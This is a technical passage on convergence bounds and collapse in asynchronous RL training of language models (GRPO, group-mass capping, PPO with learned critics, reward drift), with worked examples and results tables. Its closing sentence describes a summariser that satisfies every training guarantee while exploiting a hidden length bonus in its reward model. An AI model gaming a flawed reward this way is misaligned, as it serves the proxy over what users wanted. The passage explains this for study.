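At a step size of 0.001, almost all of the bound comes from drift, because the policy moves too slowly to keep up with the objective. At 0.05, the policy follows the objective closely, but it moves so far in eight updates that the old gradients become inaccurate. The bound is lowest, at just under 0.010, when the step size is about 0.0037.

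A simpler case shows the same conflict without inequalities. Suppose the summary length that readers prefer grows by 0.01 words per update, and each update closes a fraction η of the gap between the policy's length and the preferred one. The policy ends up 0.01/η words behind, which is 10 words at η = 0.001 and 0.2 words at η = 0.05. Using a gap measured eight updates earlier doesn't change this final distance, but it lowers the limit on the step size η from 2 to about 0.18. Above that limit, the policy overshoots by more each time.

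Drift also makes delay more harmful. In the first example, removing the delay would lower the best bound only from 0.0100 to 0.0089. If the objective changed a hundred times as fast, the best step size would be about 0.023 and the bound 0.14. Removing the delay would then allow steps of 0.045 and lower the bound to 0.089. A team whose reward model changes quickly therefore gains more from fresh rollouts than a team whose reward model is frozen.

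These are upper limits under assumed constants. Nobody has measured L, G and V together for a language model, so the example shows only the direction of each effect, and its step sizes do not translate into learning rates for Adam.

### Collapse in asynchronous GRPO

In the delay term, η and τ appear only as a product, so halving the learning rate should allow twice the lag. A 2026 study of asynchronous GRPO found this pattern in Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained on 7,500 maths problems without correcting for old rollouts, and sent the latest policy to the generating machines once every S updates. The table shows the update at which each run collapsed, and the results were the same for both models.

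| Updates between refreshes (S) | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs were stable when S · η was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. In further runs with the larger model and S = 32, a product of 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ was stable for about 1,400 updates.

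The runs that collapsed did so when the number of updates multiplied by η reached 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, regardless of S. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, tested only at S = 16, collapsed at twice that value.

The accompanying theory assumes that the objective is smooth near the current policy and bounds the bias from old rollouts by a constant times S · η, which matches the delay term derived above. A simplified model explains the timing. Adam-style optimisers keep the size of each update roughly proportional to η, even when the gradient grows or shrinks. If old rollouts keep pushing the policy in one direction, the policy leaves the region where they are informative after travelling a fixed total distance.

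In the unstable range, lowering the learning rate therefore only postpones the collapse. With S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁷, a team that stopped after 300 updates would have concluded that its settings were safe. The timing rule does not apply below the boundary. By that rule, a run at η = 8 × 10⁻⁸ should have collapsed at update 400, but it did not.

The theory matches the experiments less closely than the table suggests. Neighbouring settings mostly differ by a factor of two or more, and most were run with only one random seed. The researchers also recorded collapse only at policy refreshes, so with S = 32 every recorded collapse time had to be a multiple of 32. In the experiments on gradient alignment control (GAC), collapse came earlier at longer lags, which does not fit the timing rule.

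An older theory for ordinary SGD also ties the step size inversely to delay. *Toward Understanding the Impact of Staleness in Distributed Machine Learning* (2018) proves convergence with the step size at update k set to

μ / ( s · L · √k )

where s is the maximum delay and μ measures gradient coherence, the extent to which past gradients still agree with the current one. Here agreement is good, because an old gradient that still points the right way does little damage. In the GAC experiments, by contrast, strong agreement between consecutive updates came before a collapse. The two findings are compatible, since updates can agree because they are all right or because they repeat the same error. The 2026 runs show how hard this is to use as a warning. Stable runs sometimes had strongly aligned gradients early on, and near the stability boundary the alignment rose only around the time of the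 collapse.

Lowering the learning rate, the usual remedy for lag, makes the drift term larger. If the reward model is also changing, it is better to shorten the lag, which reduces the delay error without slowing the policy down. None of the 2026 runs tested this, because their reward did not change.

### Capping the weights of a group

In asynchronous SGD, a delayed gradient is correct for the old parameters but not for the current ones. Exact importance weights remove this error at any delay, so delay causes bias only when practical methods limit the weights.

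He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, prove a bound for GRPO-style training with the same three parts as the one derived above, except that V is absent because the reward is fixed. They then look for the limit on the weights that removes as little as possible. Their method, group-mass capping (GMC), averages the weights of all the answers to a prompt. If the average exceeds 1 + ε, GMC scales them all by the same factor to bring the average down to 1 + ε.

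Suppose four answers have weights of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 4.0, which average 1.5, and ε is 0.2. GMC multiplies them all by 0.8, giving 0.4, 0.56, 0.64 and 3.2. An earlier method, TIC-GRPO, drops any answer with a weight above 1.2, so it would discard the fourth answer and bring the average down to 0.5. If the weights were 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and 2.0, their average would be 1.0, so GMC would leave them unchanged, while TIC-GRPO would still drop the last one.

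The main theorem bounds the average squared gradient after N updates by a constant times

1/(ηN) + (1 + ε) · η + (1 + ε)³ · η⁴ · τ̄₄ / log²(1 + 2ε)

where τ̄₄ is the average fourth power of the delay. The delay term contains η⁴ instead of the η² in the earlier bound because bias arises only when the cap takes effect. The KL divergence between the old and current policies limits this bias. It grows with the square of the distance between them, and the bound squares the bias again.

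For TIC-GRPO, the proof gives the same formula with a smaller denominator. At ε = 0.2, its delay term is about 460 times as large, though choosing the best step size for each method reduces the ratio to about 3.4. These ratios compare upper bounds, so the real difference may be smaller.

The fourth power makes rare long delays important again. If 999 rollouts in 1,000 are two updates old and one is 100 updates old, the average delay is only 2.1, but τ̄₄ is about 100,000, compared with 16 if all were two updates old. Discarding the old rollout would tighten the bound, but He and colleagues exclude systems that filter rollouts by completion time because such filtering is biased against long answers.

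The theorem also assumes that the gradient of each token's log-probability changes smoothly with the parameters, and that every policy gives every token at least a minimum probability. The minimum can be very small because only its logarithm affects the bound. A system that samples only from the few most probable tokens would break the second assumption.

The experiments used Qwen3 models and maths problems. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a fixed delay of 128 updates, accuracy on MATH500 was 59.0% for GMC, 55.4% for TIC-GRPO and 35.3% for plain GRPO. Without delay, all three performed similarly. A second test made longer answers arrive later, with average delays of about 140 to 160 updates. The table shows average accuracy (%) on six maths benchmarks, using several sampled answers per problem.

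| Policy | GRPO | GAC | TIC-GRPO | GMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 21.6 | 21.5 | 37.8 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 28.0 | 28.8 | 51.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 36.1 | 35.6 | 58.0 | 59.6 |

Most of the gain over plain GRPO comes from weighting and limiting whole answers, which TIC-GRPO already does. GMC adds another 1.6 to 4.5 points. When each policy wrote its most likely answer instead, TIC-GRPO did slightly better than GMC with the 4-billion-parameter model.

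GAC had almost no effect here, although it nearly matched synchronous training in its original experiments. Those experiments used delays of at most 32 updates, so GAC may fail when rollouts are much older.

### PPO with a value network that is still learning

In PPO, the policy's updates depend on the predictions of the value network, also called the critic, and each policy update changes what the critic should predict. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) bound the errors of the policy and the critic at once in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*.

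They add up the errors from optimisation, noise, repeated use of the same batch and clipping. Feedback between the two networks multiplies this total by

1 / ( 1 − coupling strength )

The guarantee requires a coupling strength below 1. This strength is proportional to the square of the ratio of the policy's step size to the value network's. At a strength of 0.8, feedback multiplies the errors by 5. Halving the policy's step size lowers the strength to 0.2 and the multiplier to 1.25. Meeting the condition is enough to control the errors, but a run that violates it may still be stable.

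The coupling disappears when λ = 1 in generalised advantage estimation, because the value network's errors then cancel on average, just as a shift in the reward does. Clipping and reused data still cause errors.

If the policy moves just as far between batches, a narrower PPO clipping range cuts off more of the samples and distorts the gradient more, even though it seems more cautious. Reducing the range from 20% to 10% makes the theorem's clipping term about 3.4 times as large.

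If the policy's step size shrinks as T^(−3/5) and the value network's as T^(−2/5), both average errors shrink as T^(−2/5), provided batches grow and the permitted KL divergence per batch falls. Reducing the errors tenfold then takes about 316 times as many updates, compared with 100 times under the basic SGD result. An extension to bounded delays adds error terms and restricts the value network's step size.

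The assumptions are far from language-model practice. The value network must be able to represent the true values exactly, its loss must be convex near the solution, and the policy must give every relevant action a minimum probability. The analysis also uses raw advantages, whereas many PPO implementations normalise them.

Su and colleagues tested the mechanisms on two tiny artificial problems. In a two-step problem, the errors of the policy and the value network fell together. In an eight-step problem with 64 updates per batch, their measure of how much value errors distorted clipping was 0.0020 with a slow value network and 0.0004 with a fast one. They describe these tests as checks of the mechanisms, not of the predicted rate.

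The analysis assumes a fixed reward. Refitting a reward model would change the value network's target even if the policy stayed the same. In the earlier example, a refit that added 5 points to both answers raised the correct prediction from 0.95 to 5.95, and the theorem has no term for such a change.

### Where the comparison with delay breaks down

A delayed gradient is computed for the right objective but at old parameters. Smaller steps keep the old parameters closer to the current ones, so this error shrinks toward zero as the step size does. But smaller steps don't correct the scores from an outdated reward model. When a refit swapped the scores of answers A and B, the old scores gave an update in exactly the opposite direction to the new ones, even though the policy had not moved.

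Reward drift can also depend on the policy. The bound treats V as a given amount of change, which makes sense if people's tastes shift for outside reasons. In iterated or continuous RLHF, the policy's own outputs train the next reward model, so larger steps can cause larger changes in the objective. Suppose the objective changes by at most c for each unit of distance that the policy moves. V can then be as large as c · η · G · T, which makes the drift term

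2V/(ηT) = 2cG

The step size cancels out of the drift term, so tuning η cannot reduce it. With c = 0.01 and G = 1, the term is 0.02 at every learning rate. The condition for repeated retraining to converge, κ · s / m < 1, accounts for this feedback directly but requires strong convexity.

The average gradient can also be small when the policy is poor. Without a KL penalty, a policy that writes the worse of the two answers 99.9% of the time has a squared gradient of about 10⁻⁸, far below any of the totals in the example. We can infer the policy's quality from a small gradient only under an extra condition that rules out such plateaus, like the weak gradient domination that Gaur and colleagues assume in their bilevel analysis.

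V also does not measure how far the best policy moves, since a small change in scores can move that policy a long way. The variation budget for changing preferences measures how far the best parameters move, so a run can have a small V and a large variation budget.

All these guarantees concern the objective that training uses. With a frozen reward model and fresh rollouts, V and the delay bias are both zero, and with suitable step sizes, the bound approaches zero as the run gets longer. The summariser whose reward model has a hidden bonus for length can meet all these conditions and still write summaries that are too long.
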